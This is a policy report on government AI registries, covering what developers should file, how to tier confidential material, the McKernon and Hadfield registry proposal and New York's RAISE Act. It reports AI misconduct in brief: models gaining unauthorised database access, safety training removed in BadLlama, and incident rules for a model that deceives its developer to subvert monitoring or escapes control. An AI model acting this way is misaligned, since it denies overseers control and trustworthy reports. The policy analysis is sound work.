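# What government AI registries should collect, and how to store the most sensitive part

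## What an AI registry is and what it can record

A government AI registry is a record of AI models, or of the companies that develop them, that a public authority keeps for oversight. Governments have long kept similar records of companies, securities dealers, medicines, chemicals and the laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. AI registries are newer, and recent proposals deal mainly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Engineers also use "model registry" to mean a private database in which a developer tracks versions of its own models. A review of AI regulation by the research group Convergence Analysis (2024) distinguishes the two senses. This report covers only government registries.

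A registry links a model to someone accountable for it. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) compares this to company registration. A company that registers must name an agent to accept legal papers on its behalf, and a lawsuit or public enforcement action starts when someone hands the agent those papers. If a model is unregistered, an authority with a complaint about it must first find out whom to contact.

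A registry also shows which AI models exist. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly observed in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023) that policymakers knew about generative AI only what companies had chosen to disclose, and that the companies could only guess what their competitors had. A registry helps with enforcement too, because a rule for models above some threshold is hard to apply without a list of them.

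Hadfield and colleagues expect most developers who register to mean no harm. They think a registry is useful partly because a developer who should be on it but isn't deserves a closer look. This is sensible, but a registry lists only the developers who came forward, so officials need another way to notice who is missing. The proposal would therefore forbid customers to use unregistered models, which gives every buyer a reason to check the registry.

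The information is useful even before any rule depends on it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while late ones may leave society exposed to serious harm. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung et al., 2024) assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers are best placed to improve safety practices but have incentives that diverge from the public interest. If both papers are right, an authority that collects no information until it knows what to regulate may wait a long time.

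### Four sorts of record

People call several different things registries, which are easiest to tell apart by what makes up a single entry.

Each entry in a registry of developers is a company. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the state's business law, requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before developing or operating a frontier model in the state. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

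Each entry in a model registry covers one model, but what counts as one model is not always obvious. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, was a family of eight models when it was published and had grown to at least fifty by 2024. McKernon and colleagues would therefore let a developer file full entries for the most capable members of a family and little more than names for the rest.

A public register of AI systems in use lists applications and records little about the underlying models. New York City began one under a 2019 mayoral order, for software that helps city agencies make decisions. Each entry gave the agency, the tool's name, its purpose and function, and the date it came into use. This kind of register is useful to residents who want to know whether an agency used software in a decision about them.

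A channel for periodic reports collects a series of filings and keeps no standing entry. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies with models above a computing threshold to report repeatedly on their training plans, who possessed the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. No binding federal requirement has replaced it. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam, 2026) describes the current administration's measures as largely voluntary and says the bills before Congress have not yet become law, while several states have imposed their own duties.

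Actual laws mix these forms. China's algorithm registry, announced in 2021, began with recommendation algorithms and now also covers generative models. Providers file their name, the field of application and a self-assessment. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems that Convergence Analysis likens to a contact directory, because the law's heavier duties are in other provisions. New York's law combines registration of developers with public reports on models, incident reports and recurring summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A government that has an AI registry may therefore know nothing about how a particular model performs.

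### What the record can contain

Almost any registry starts with the developer's legal name, registration number and address, an emergency contact, the names of its models and whether each is on the market. Most of this is already public. Some related information is more sensitive, such as client lists, detailed finances and the names of employees with access to a model, whom a thief might try to bribe or threaten.

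Training compute is the amount of calculation used to make a model, measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. New York's law, like several others, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it. GPT-3's largest version had 175 billion. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one input, so McKernon and colleagues ask for both the total number and the average number active.

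Regulators like these figures because they roughly track capability and developers can work them out fairly easily, for instance by calculating compute from the hardware and training time. But the relation between compute and capability changes over time. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. If it halves every eight months, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take about 1.25 × 10^25 after two years, or three halvings. The new model would have the same abilities but fall well under the legal threshold, so a registry that records only compute would miss it. The figures are also commercially sensitive, because a competitor who learns how much compute and data went into a known result learns something about the method. Developers guard the details of training data and model design even more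 closely.

Capability assessments address the drift directly. An evaluation is a test, or set of tests, run on a model, and a capability assessment is a judgement, based on evaluations, of what the model can do, especially anything dangerous. The evaluation metric is the measure used to report a result, together with the rule for scoring it. Suppose a model attempts fifty exercises in breaking into a practice computer network and completes twenty, a success rate of 40 per cent. Two developers could report that same rate for models with very different abilities, depending on how many tries each model had at each exercise, which tools it could use and whether a half-finished break-in counted.

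McKernon and colleagues distinguish evaluations of capability from those of safety (whether the model could cause harm by accident or misuse), security (whether an outsider could gain access to it) and alignment (whether its goals match those of its users). The results range from a one-line score to a record of every attempt. A score alone seldom helps an attacker much, but a full record may contain a request that got past the model's safeguards or a working piece of attack software, and publishing the record would make these available to anyone.

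Security details describe how a developer protects its weights, code and data from theft or tampering. Nuclear power plants in the United States already give their regulator security plans that cover both guards and computers. An authority needs an account of a developer's protections to judge whether a dangerous model is secure, but the same account would help a thief. The exact location of a data centre raises a similar problem, which is one reason McKernon and colleagues would leave detailed hardware information out of the registry.

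Model weights differ from everything else on the list because they are, for practical purposes, the model itself rather than information about it. They are the values of the model's parameters, which are set in training and determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable machines, outside the developer's control, and can also retrain it. McKernon and colleagues cite the BadLlama experiment, in which researchers cheaply trained away the safety behaviour of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released. If the weights are still secret, a stolen copy is close to a total and irreversible loss. If the developer has already published them, as Meta had, a registry has no secret to protect.

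Incidents are events in which a model caused serious harm or nearly did. Ziosi and colleagues mention models that exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. An incident report can be short. Under New York's law, it gives the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A report is sensitive if it describes a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

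### Reasons for secrecy, and where to keep what is secret

People give three reasons for keeping such material from the public, and each calls for different precautions. The first is that it is a trade secret, meaning that its value depends on competitors not having it. Disclosure hurts the owner, who may consent to it, and the damage shrinks as rivals catch up. The second is that it is hazardous and could help someone cause serious harm if it became public. The victims would be outsiders, so a developer's willingness to publish is not enough to justify disclosure. The third is that it is valuable enough that a criminal group or a foreign state will work to steal it, wherever it is stored.

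A promise of confidentiality does much to protect trade secrets because it binds the officials who read them, but it does not bind an intruder. Unpublished weights fall under all three headings, a client list falls mainly under the first, and working instructions for misuse are dangerous even if they have no commercial value. A file that gathers every large developer's security arrangements in one office may well attract thieves more than any single developer's copy.

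Four working labels help in sorting the possibilities. They are a convenience, and no one law uses them as a set.

- The public tier is the part of a registry, or of the reports tied to it, that anyone can read.
- The confidential tier is what developers file with the authority and its authorised staff can read, but the public cannot.
- The restricted tier holds the most sensitive filings, in a separate system that only named people with a need for them can open.
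- Material held by the developer never reaches the authority's files. The developer keeps it, and inspectors see it on the premises or the developer produces it on request.

The last option removes the risk of a leak from a government database, but the authority must rely on the developer to preserve the material unaltered and to produce it when asked.

### Two older registries

Splitting a record in this way is ordinary practice. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, requires companies that make or import more than a tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency. The January 2020 version of the law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), requires the agency to publish the substance's classification and labelling, the result of each toxicity study and the guidance on safe use online, free of charge. The agency also publishes trade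 names, summaries of the studies and the company's registered tonnage band, unless the company justifies an objection and the agency accepts it. The full composition of a mixture, the precise tonnage and the links between a manufacturer and its customers normally stay confidential. People can request other information from the agency under a further provision, quoted by the European Ombudsman, subject to the same protections.

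Two features of this arrangement would carry over to AI fairly well. First, the authority can hold an exact figure while the public sees only a range. A company's output is published online as "100 to 1,000 tonnes", for example, and a model's training compute could be published as a range too. Second, the agency may disclose even commercial details that are normally protected when urgent action is essential to protect health, safety or the environment.

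The US Food and Drug Administration similarly separates public from confidential information about medicines. McKernon and colleagues describe a database in which anyone can look up basic facts about a drug and whether the agency has approved it, so patients can check that a medicine is legitimate. Proprietary details, including clinical trial data, remain confidential.

Both examples mostly concern trade secrets, so they are weaker analogies when the danger is misuse. A published toxicity result helps people handle a chemical carefully, but publishing a sufficiently detailed test of an AI model's ability to help with a weapon could give readers some of that help. A closer precedent for such test results is the International Atomic Energy Agency's database of nuclear material. Only authorised staff and member states can consult most of it, because knowledge of quantities and locations could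 assist theft or sabotage.

There are four competing positions on how to divide the record for AI. Hadfield and colleagues, and later McKernon and colleagues, want a short registry that the government keeps almost entirely confidential. California and New York require developers to publish reports on their models and give the state further information confidentially. The European Union requires developers to draw up full documentation and provide it to a regulator. The most demanding position is that the state should examine tests, code and weights itself. Supporters of these positions disagree about how much evaluation detail an overseer needs, whether developers should ever hand over weights, whether governments can keep such records safe, and who should check the material that the public cannot see.

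## The case for a short registry kept almost wholly confidential

Hadfield and colleagues published their proposal in July 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. It would require any developer whose next model went slightly beyond GPT-4 to describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities in confidence to a secure government office. The model and its training data would stay with the developer. In the United States, the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security could run the office, and existing law on export controls and sensitive information might allow it to start before Congress passed a new law. A developer that filed an inadequate or deceptive description would at least lose its registration, which would take the model off the market because deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal.

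Hadfield (2026) has since defended the idea more fully in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. She borrows the term "legibility" from James Scott, who used it for a state's ability to see the land and people it governs, for instance through property maps and fixed surnames. Most products are fairly legible. A regulator worried about a car can buy one, take it apart and use published engineering to predict how it will behave. Frontier models are less legible because outsiders cannot rebuild the largest ones, nobody fully understands how they work, and the staff who know most have promised to keep company secrets. A registry would require developers to tell the state what they know.

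For the same reason, Hadfield sets the threshold at the limit of what the government knows, which may be well below the level at which models become dangerous. An authority would therefore not have to show that a model is dangerous before asking for a filing. In return, the requirements would be light, and developers could register without running any particular test or meeting any standard.

### The list of fields

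McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, worked the idea out in detail in 2024. Developers would register a model before giving the public access to it if it passed any one of several thresholds, with suggested values of 10^26 operations of training compute, 10^14 tokens of training data (small units of data, such as words or parts of words) or 10^12 active parameters. The compute threshold would fall to 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on data from dangerous fields, such as biological sequences or cyberattacks, or shown to be able to help people enter those fields. McKernon and colleagues chose the numbers to exclude every model on the market before January 2024.

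| Field | What the developer would file |
|---|---|
| Identity | Legal name and contacts; the model's name, release date and market status |
| Openness | The licence, and whether users can obtain the weights, training data or source code |
| Size | Total parameters, correct to within 10 per cent, and the average number active in use |
| Training compute | All operations, including later retraining and fine-tuning, to within 10 per cent |
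| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5 per cent, and the types of data, chosen from a list |
| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, and notable departures from standard designs |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity, and the cloud provider if there is one |
| Security | A description of how the developer protects weights, data and code |
| Evaluations | The nature and results of tests the developer has already run |
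| Use | A few plain sentences on the model's purpose and its known alternative uses |
| Monitoring | What the developer tracks after release, and what triggers a response |

To win developers' cooperation, the registry would collect limited detail about training data. Developers would tick categories and, at first, would not have to name their sources or say whether the material was under copyright. Companies guard their sources as a competitive advantage and fear lawsuits over them, so demanding a full list might delay the whole registry. Officials could still learn something about risk from the categories, since one covers genetic and biological data and another covers the properties of chemicals.

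The architecture field should similarly give an expert enough detail to tell the model from others that perform differently, but not enough to copy it. A developer would therefore report the number and kind of layers in the network and whether it can draw on an external memory, but not the exact configuration. McKernon and colleagues admit that officials will struggle to check such descriptions, which may tempt developers to keep them vague.

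The tolerances allow for honest difficulty in measurement, but they can affect who registers near a threshold. A developer whose model actually took 1.05 × 10^26 operations could calculate 0.95 × 10^26, stay within the 10 per cent tolerance and conclude that it need not register. The simplest remedy is to ask any developer whose figure is within that tolerance of the threshold to file.

Grouping models into families spares developers from filing a full entry for every new version. They would file a full entry only when a version exceeded the most capable version so far by 20 per cent in size, compute or training data, or, once reliable tests exist, by a similar amount in a dangerous capability. A model released more than two years after the family's first registration would start a new family, to allow for better algorithms. Developers would have an incentive to put all their models into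 one family. McKernon and colleagues try to remove this incentive by holding every member of a family to the same security and openness requirements.

The 20 per cent rule has a loophole if officials apply it literally. Four successive versions, each 19 per cent larger than the last, would double the model's size without triggering a full entry. Measuring each version against the last full entry would solve this. Developers would also have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year, which should catch some of this gradual growth. The US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reporting would put developers under constant administrative pressure, while annual updates would leave the registry out of date for part of each year.

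### Why the list leaves out most hardware

A detailed hardware record would expose the locations of data centres to saboteurs and spies, and its inventories of AI chips could help someone plan a cyberattack on a particular centre. Developers would also resist handing it over. McKernon and colleagues might have accepted these drawbacks if they had seen a clear and immediate way for officials to use the information. They mention that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, disagrees and wants developers to disclose both their chips and the physical location of their computing.

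The list keeps the total capacity of the developer's computing clusters and the name of any cloud provider. McKernon and colleagues also ask, less firmly, for the number and models of chips. This is a little hard to reconcile with their warning that such figures could help an attacker.

Leaving out the hardware makes other entries harder to check. McKernon and colleagues want compute figures to come within 10 per cent of an independent assessment, and developers normally calculate compute from their hardware and training time. Suppose the registry did show a cluster that can perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second, and an official learned that training lasted 90 days. At full capacity the cluster would have performed about 3.1 × 10^26 operations, but training uses only part of a cluster's capacity. If it used 40 per cent, the model took about 1.24 × 10^26 operations and had to be registered.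 If it used 30 per cent, the model took about 0.93 × 10^26 and fell below the compute threshold. The official could rule out an absurd figure but would need the developer's logs to check a plausible one. An inspector could read those logs on the developer's premises, so the registry would not have to store them.

### Why nearly everything starts out confidential

McKernon and colleagues would at first open the registry only to approved officials, partly because much of the material is commercially sensitive or hazardous. They also argue that a private registry would be quicker to set up, because developers would resist it less and lawyers would not have to settle beforehand which items existing law protects from publication. They count reduced public scrutiny as another advantage. This last argument is uncomfortable because, although less scrutiny may help a registry get started, it also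 makes it harder for outsiders to notice if officials run it badly.

Hadfield's comparison with tax is more persuasive. Tax officials see a company's commercial details because they need them to do their job, and this isn't treated as a reason to publish them. Legislators can still adopt separate rules on what developers must publish. Hadfield and colleagues contrasted their plan with the then-draft EU AI Act, which would have put details of large models in a public database. They still expected the government to share information that was not a trade secret.

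The public could use the registry only to look up whether a model is on it. Buyers need this because they would face penalties for using an unregistered model, much as American employers do for knowingly hiring someone who is not authorized to work in the country. McKernon and colleagues propose a searchable list with a unique identifier for each model, along with a certificate or logo for developers to display, like the padlock a browser shows for a secure website. The duty to check might begin six to twelve months after the registry opened, to give buyers time to learn about it. Authorities would concentrate on businesses, since prosecuting every individual who used an unregistered chatbot would be a poor use of money. Developers who failed to register could also face fines set as a share of turnover, but McKernon and colleagues rely mainly on customers to enforce registration because this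 needs fewer inspectors.

Hadfield has since suggested that software might check a model's registration each time a customer's program calls the model. An authority could then halt the model's deployment quickly by suspending its registration. It might do this if one developer reported a dangerous capability that others had not yet tested for.

This would make the registry much more powerful than its short list of fields suggests. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that some schemes called registration work as licensing, under which a company needs the government's permission to act. (Cuéllar, who helped write the 2023 proposal, also co-wrote this critique.) A registry whose keeper can switch off a model comes close to licensing. If the filings are secret, a hospital or bank could lose a model it depends on without being able to find out why.

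### What a short registry would miss

A minimal registry collects what developers already know. A developer that has never tested whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon can truthfully report no such known capability. Its entry would look better than that of a competitor that tested carefully and found a problem. If a bad result could also lead to suspension, a cautious lawyer might advise against running the test.

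Hadfield's partial answer is that an authority with entries from every developer could see that one company had tested for something and the others had not. She also expects that having to file would make companies keep better track of what they are building. But the registry she describes would not require the other companies to run the missing test. McKernon and colleagues would add compulsory evaluations once good ones exist, so until then officials could notice a missing test without having the power to require it.

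Guha and colleagues suggest a cheap improvement borrowed from medicine, where researchers register clinical trials. AI developers could likewise register their tests, stating which data, metrics and procedures they use. If they had to register before testing, they would find it harder to run several tests and report only the most flattering result, though they could still decline to test at all.

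Because developers register models only before public release, the registry would also omit any model that a company uses solely for its own work. McKernon and colleagues concede that a model can do harm earlier, for instance if testers lose control of it or a thief copies its weights, and they think governments should eventually see models in development. They chose the later date because early figures are unreliable and many experimental models never reach the public. That is sensible for a first version, but officials would learn nothing from such a registry about the models that New York's law covers through its summaries of internal use.

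### The objection from burden

Critics of mandatory filing worry about nearly the opposite failure, in which developers fill in forms that officials cannot use. Guha and colleagues point out that registration is harder than it looks because someone has to verify the entries, and for AI this may take an in-depth audit that the authority has neither the staff nor the legal power to carry out.

Supporters of a short registry point to clinical trials in the United States, whose sponsors must record their results in a federal database. In one sample of trials, almost 55 per cent broke the reporting rules. The sponsors risked penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials avoided imposing them. If compliance and enforcement were as weak for an AI registry, honest developers would spend some effort on reporting, and the government would learn little about the rest.

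The burden could also grow, because each time an authority lowers its compute threshold to keep up with more efficient models, it brings in smaller companies and research groups. Guha and colleagues fear that onerous requirements would concentrate development in large firms. They also point out that much of what is known about large models comes from research and open-source work, which a badly designed registry would slow down. Companies with the means may also design around the threshold. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia produced slower ones that fell below the limit.

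Some of this applies only weakly to a registry of frontier models. Guha and colleagues worry about the number of models to be registered because Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, already held more than 120,000, but a threshold of 10^26 operations would exclude almost all of these. Most of the 2024 fields also require figures that a large developer already has. Registration can improve behaviour too. Guha and colleagues cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register.

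Checking is a more serious problem. McKernon and colleagues want officials to run the registry themselves, with little outsourcing, to build government expertise, and Hadfield hopes the registry will become the starting point for any later AI agency. This is somewhat circular, because officials need expertise to use the filings and are supposed to gain it from them. It could still work if the government hired technical staff before the first filings arrived. Without such staff, what happened with clinical trials would probably happen here too.

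The technology industry complains mostly about having to follow many different sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued at a panel in December that inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most and could drive some services out of difficult states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

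His association's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the economist expects from faster adoption of AI, and the whole figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't show what a single registry filing would cost.

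President Trump took up the complaint about conflicting rules in his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of fifty state ones and told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. He also asked the Secretary of Commerce to identify state laws that might violate the Constitution, including its protection of free speech, by compelling companies to disclose information. Shortening the form would not fully answer that objection, because it concerns whether a state may demand the information at all.

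But the same order told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Even an administration hostile to AI regulation left room for a national filing requirement. McKernon and colleagues also want a national registry, with requirements similar enough to other countries' that registering in several places adds little burden. Much of the industry's complaint therefore supports the kind of registry they propose.

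A year after the order, Congress has still not passed a national standard. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules could override conflicting state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to do this.

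Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers only developers that train models above 10^26 operations, the same general threshold as in the 2024 proposal. It would stop states from adding their own requirements on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan outlined a revision that would let more protective state laws stand. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in that month's midterm elections, but it is still unclear what form AI legislation will take in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

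If Trahan's version passes, a developer may have to report both to the federal government and to any state with stricter rules, which is roughly what Schruers wants to avoid. McKernon and colleagues suggest that countries could recognise one another's registrations, and the same approach might work within the United States. A developer would file once with the federal government, and a stricter state would accept that filing and ask only for the missing information.

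## The case for public reports with a confidential channel

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) already allows a federal filing to replace a state one, but only for serious incidents. A state office may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is about as strict as New York's, or stricter. Developers can then follow the federal rule if they send the state a copy of each report when they file it with the federal government.

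Unlike the short confidential registry, most of the Act relies on public reports. Developers must publish their safety plans and summaries of their test results, and they file only a few documents in confidence. California adopted this approach slightly earlier in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which came into force in January 2026. Both laws use the 10^26 threshold and put extra duties on large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million). Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* confirms that New York chose these thresholds to match California's.

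### Why the sponsors chose publication

New York's legislature gave its reasons in the text of the Act, published by the New York State Senate. The major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, which legislators considered good practice. But they objected that some developers disclosed too little information or did so inconsistently. They expected compulsory, standard disclosures to inform both the public and the government. They also wanted developers to report incidents directly to the government, because officials need to learn of them quickly.

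EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety* quotes the Act's sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. Gounardes argued that innovation and safety need not conflict. Bores presented the Act as groundwork for more disclosure and further laws, so he seems not to have considered its list of documents final.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but had the legislature rewrite it. In her memorandum, she complained that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the Act much closer to SB 53. Hochul wanted the leading technology states to share one benchmark while the federal government had none.

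Publication also makes a company's promises enforceable. If a large developer breaks its own published framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. False statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The state therefore doesn't have to write technical standards itself, which is an advantage if Schuett and colleagues are right that developers know more than regulators do.

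But a company that can be penalized for breaking its own rules has a reason to write vague ones. The Act requires a detailed framework but sets no minimum level of safety. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Customers and journalists would at least see the change, which they could not do under a confidential registry.

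### Five kinds of document

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, administers the Act. Developers must produce five kinds of document, but DIGIT receives only three of them directly.

| Document | Who produces it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Large developers | Before operating a frontier model in New York, then at least every two years | DIGIT; the public sees a list of those who filed |
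| Safety framework | Large developers | Reviewed at least once a year | Anyone, apart from redacted passages |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | By the time a model is released | Anyone, apart from redacted passages |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months | Authorised DIGIT staff, and agencies with which DIGIT shares it |
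| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | DIGIT, and agencies with which it shares the report |

The disclosure statement is the closest thing New York has to a registry entry, though it registers developers, not individual models. The developer gives every name under which it does business, its main address and the address of each office in the state. It also names three people who can answer officials' questions, so that an official with an urgent question can call someone else if the first doesn't answer.

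The statement is most detailed about ownership. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or has done so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it lists only owners with 50 per cent or more. The threshold may be higher for public companies because their investors already have to disclose large holdings elsewhere.

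DIGIT will publish the names of developers that have filed, without their contact details. This list would help a buyer less than the searchable registry that McKernon and colleagues propose. A hospital could check that a company has filed, but not whether officials know about the model the hospital is buying. The Act also doesn't require customers to check anything. DIGIT could probably improve the list without a new law, because developers must include whatever information DIGIT requires in their statements. A list of the developer's frontier models would be an obvious addition.

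DIGIT opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The Act also forbids an unregistered large developer to operate a frontier model in the state, which would be a far more serious consequence. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that a state spokesperson gave no details of how officials would act against a company that didn't register.

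### What developers publish

A safety framework describes how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Among other things, it has to explain how the developer decides that a capability has become dangerous, what it does in response, and how it reviews that work before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also explain how the developer uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents, and handles the risk that a model used internally might get around the company's oversight.

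The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A model must be able to contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, by a model with no meaningful human oversight;
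- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose criminals used a model to commit 100,000 unconnected frauds of $20,000 each. The losses would reach $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. A developer could leave such frauds out of its framework and still comply with the RAISE Act, though other laws may deal with them. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

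The transparency report covers a particular model. Every frontier developer must state the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card, the longer document that many developers already publish with a new model, so the extra work may be small.

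Since summaries are enough, the developer keeps the full test results and the weights. A company might report that a model stayed below its threshold for help with biological weapons without giving the number of attempts or the scoring rule, even though the meaning of the result depends on both.

Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of material they removed and justify the removal, as far as they can without giving away the secret. They must keep the unredacted text for five years.

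A visible redaction is better than a silent omission, because a reader who sees that a developer has removed a page on biological testing at least knows that the page exists. But the RAISE Act lets the developer decide what to remove without DIGIT's approval, whereas the EU's chemicals agency can reject a company's objection to publication. The Act also gives DIGIT no express right to read the missing text. The attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but by then officials would already suspect a violation.

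Security details show the problem most clearly. A framework has to describe how the developer protects unreleased weights, and a sensible developer will redact whatever would help a thief. DIGIT then sees the same redacted page as everyone else. McKernon and colleagues' registry would collect a description of these protections in confidence, so its officials might learn more about security than New York's, even though New York's law is much longer.

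### What developers file in confidence

The RAISE Act counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available for someone outside the company to use. A model used only for the company's own work never triggers a transparency report, however capable it is. To cover this gap, large developers must send DIGIT a quarterly summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

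Current state guidance requires developers to submit each summary within 30 days of the end of a calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review. DIGIT can agree to another reasonable schedule if the developer requests one. On the standard schedule, a company that began using a dangerous model internally on 2 January 2027 might first mention it to the state on 30 April, almost four months later. Officials could use such summaries to follow a company's practices over time, but they would often arrive too late to serve as a warning.

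The office must take "all reasonable precautions" to protect these summaries and limit access to authorized staff. In the terms used earlier, this is a confidential tier with some features of a restricted one. The Act lets DIGIT decide who is authorized and doesn't require a separate storage system.

DIGIT may also share summaries and incident reports with other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. The Act allows but doesn't require DIGIT to first weigh the risk to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The Act also doesn't extend the rule on authorised staff to recipients. If DIGIT sent a summary to four agencies, five offices would hold it, and a leak from any of them would expose it.

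Incident reports are due sooner. A developer has 72 hours from when it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, whichever is earlier. A company therefore can't delay its report by keeping an internal investigation open. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Infobae notes that this warning doesn't replace the report to DIGIT. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents, but DIGIT must review only developers' reports.

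The deadline is strict but applies to few events. Theft of a frontier model's weights, or loss of control over a model, is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a developer discovered on Monday that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model, this part of the definition would not require it to tell New York by Thursday unless the theft had already hurt someone. This is strange for a law concerned with catastrophe, since officials would most want to hear of a theft before the thief had used the model.

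One part of the definition does cover near misses. Developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer initially decides whether the increase in risk is material.

From 2028, DIGIT must write an annual report for the governor and leading legislators with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. It may also include other information relevant to safety and recommend changes to the law. Anonymity will be hard with so few developers. If DIGIT received one incident report in a year and newspapers had already covered the event, readers could still identify the company without its name. DIGIT could combine incidents so thoroughly that no one could recognise them, but legislators might then learn only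 how many there were.

### An exemption with the wrong section number

New York's public-records law lets anyone request documents from a state agency unless an exemption applies. The legislature evidently meant to exempt both incident reports and the quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments, but it seems to have cited the wrong section for the summaries. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) exempts incident reports under that section and reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one". The duty to file the summaries is in section 1422, while section 1421 deals with frameworks and transparency reports.

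The same reference appears in the bill that amended the Act and in the state's published code. It is most likely a drafting error, perhaps left over from a version that placed the filing duty among the transparency requirements.

DIGIT would have a good answer to a journalist who requested a summary and argued that the exemption doesn't apply because developers file summaries under section 1422. Section 1421 doesn't require anyone to file a report on internal use, so this part of the exemption would have almost no effect unless it covered the summaries. Section 1421 does require a developer's framework to explain how it assesses the risks of internal use, so a summary could count as a report of assessments made under that section. The Act also provides for developers to submit the summaries "confidentially", which would make little sense if anyone could then obtain them.

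DIGIT would probably win, though a court that read exemptions narrowly might side with the journalist. Developers may not want to rely on that outcome when they decide how frank to be. The legislature could remove the doubt by correcting one number.

A separate clause exempts any report that DIGIT transmits to another governmental entity, so a copy of a summary in the attorney general's files is more clearly protected than the original in DIGIT's files. If DIGIT sent a copy to a federal agency, federal public-records law would govern requests to that agency, because New York can't exempt documents from federal law.

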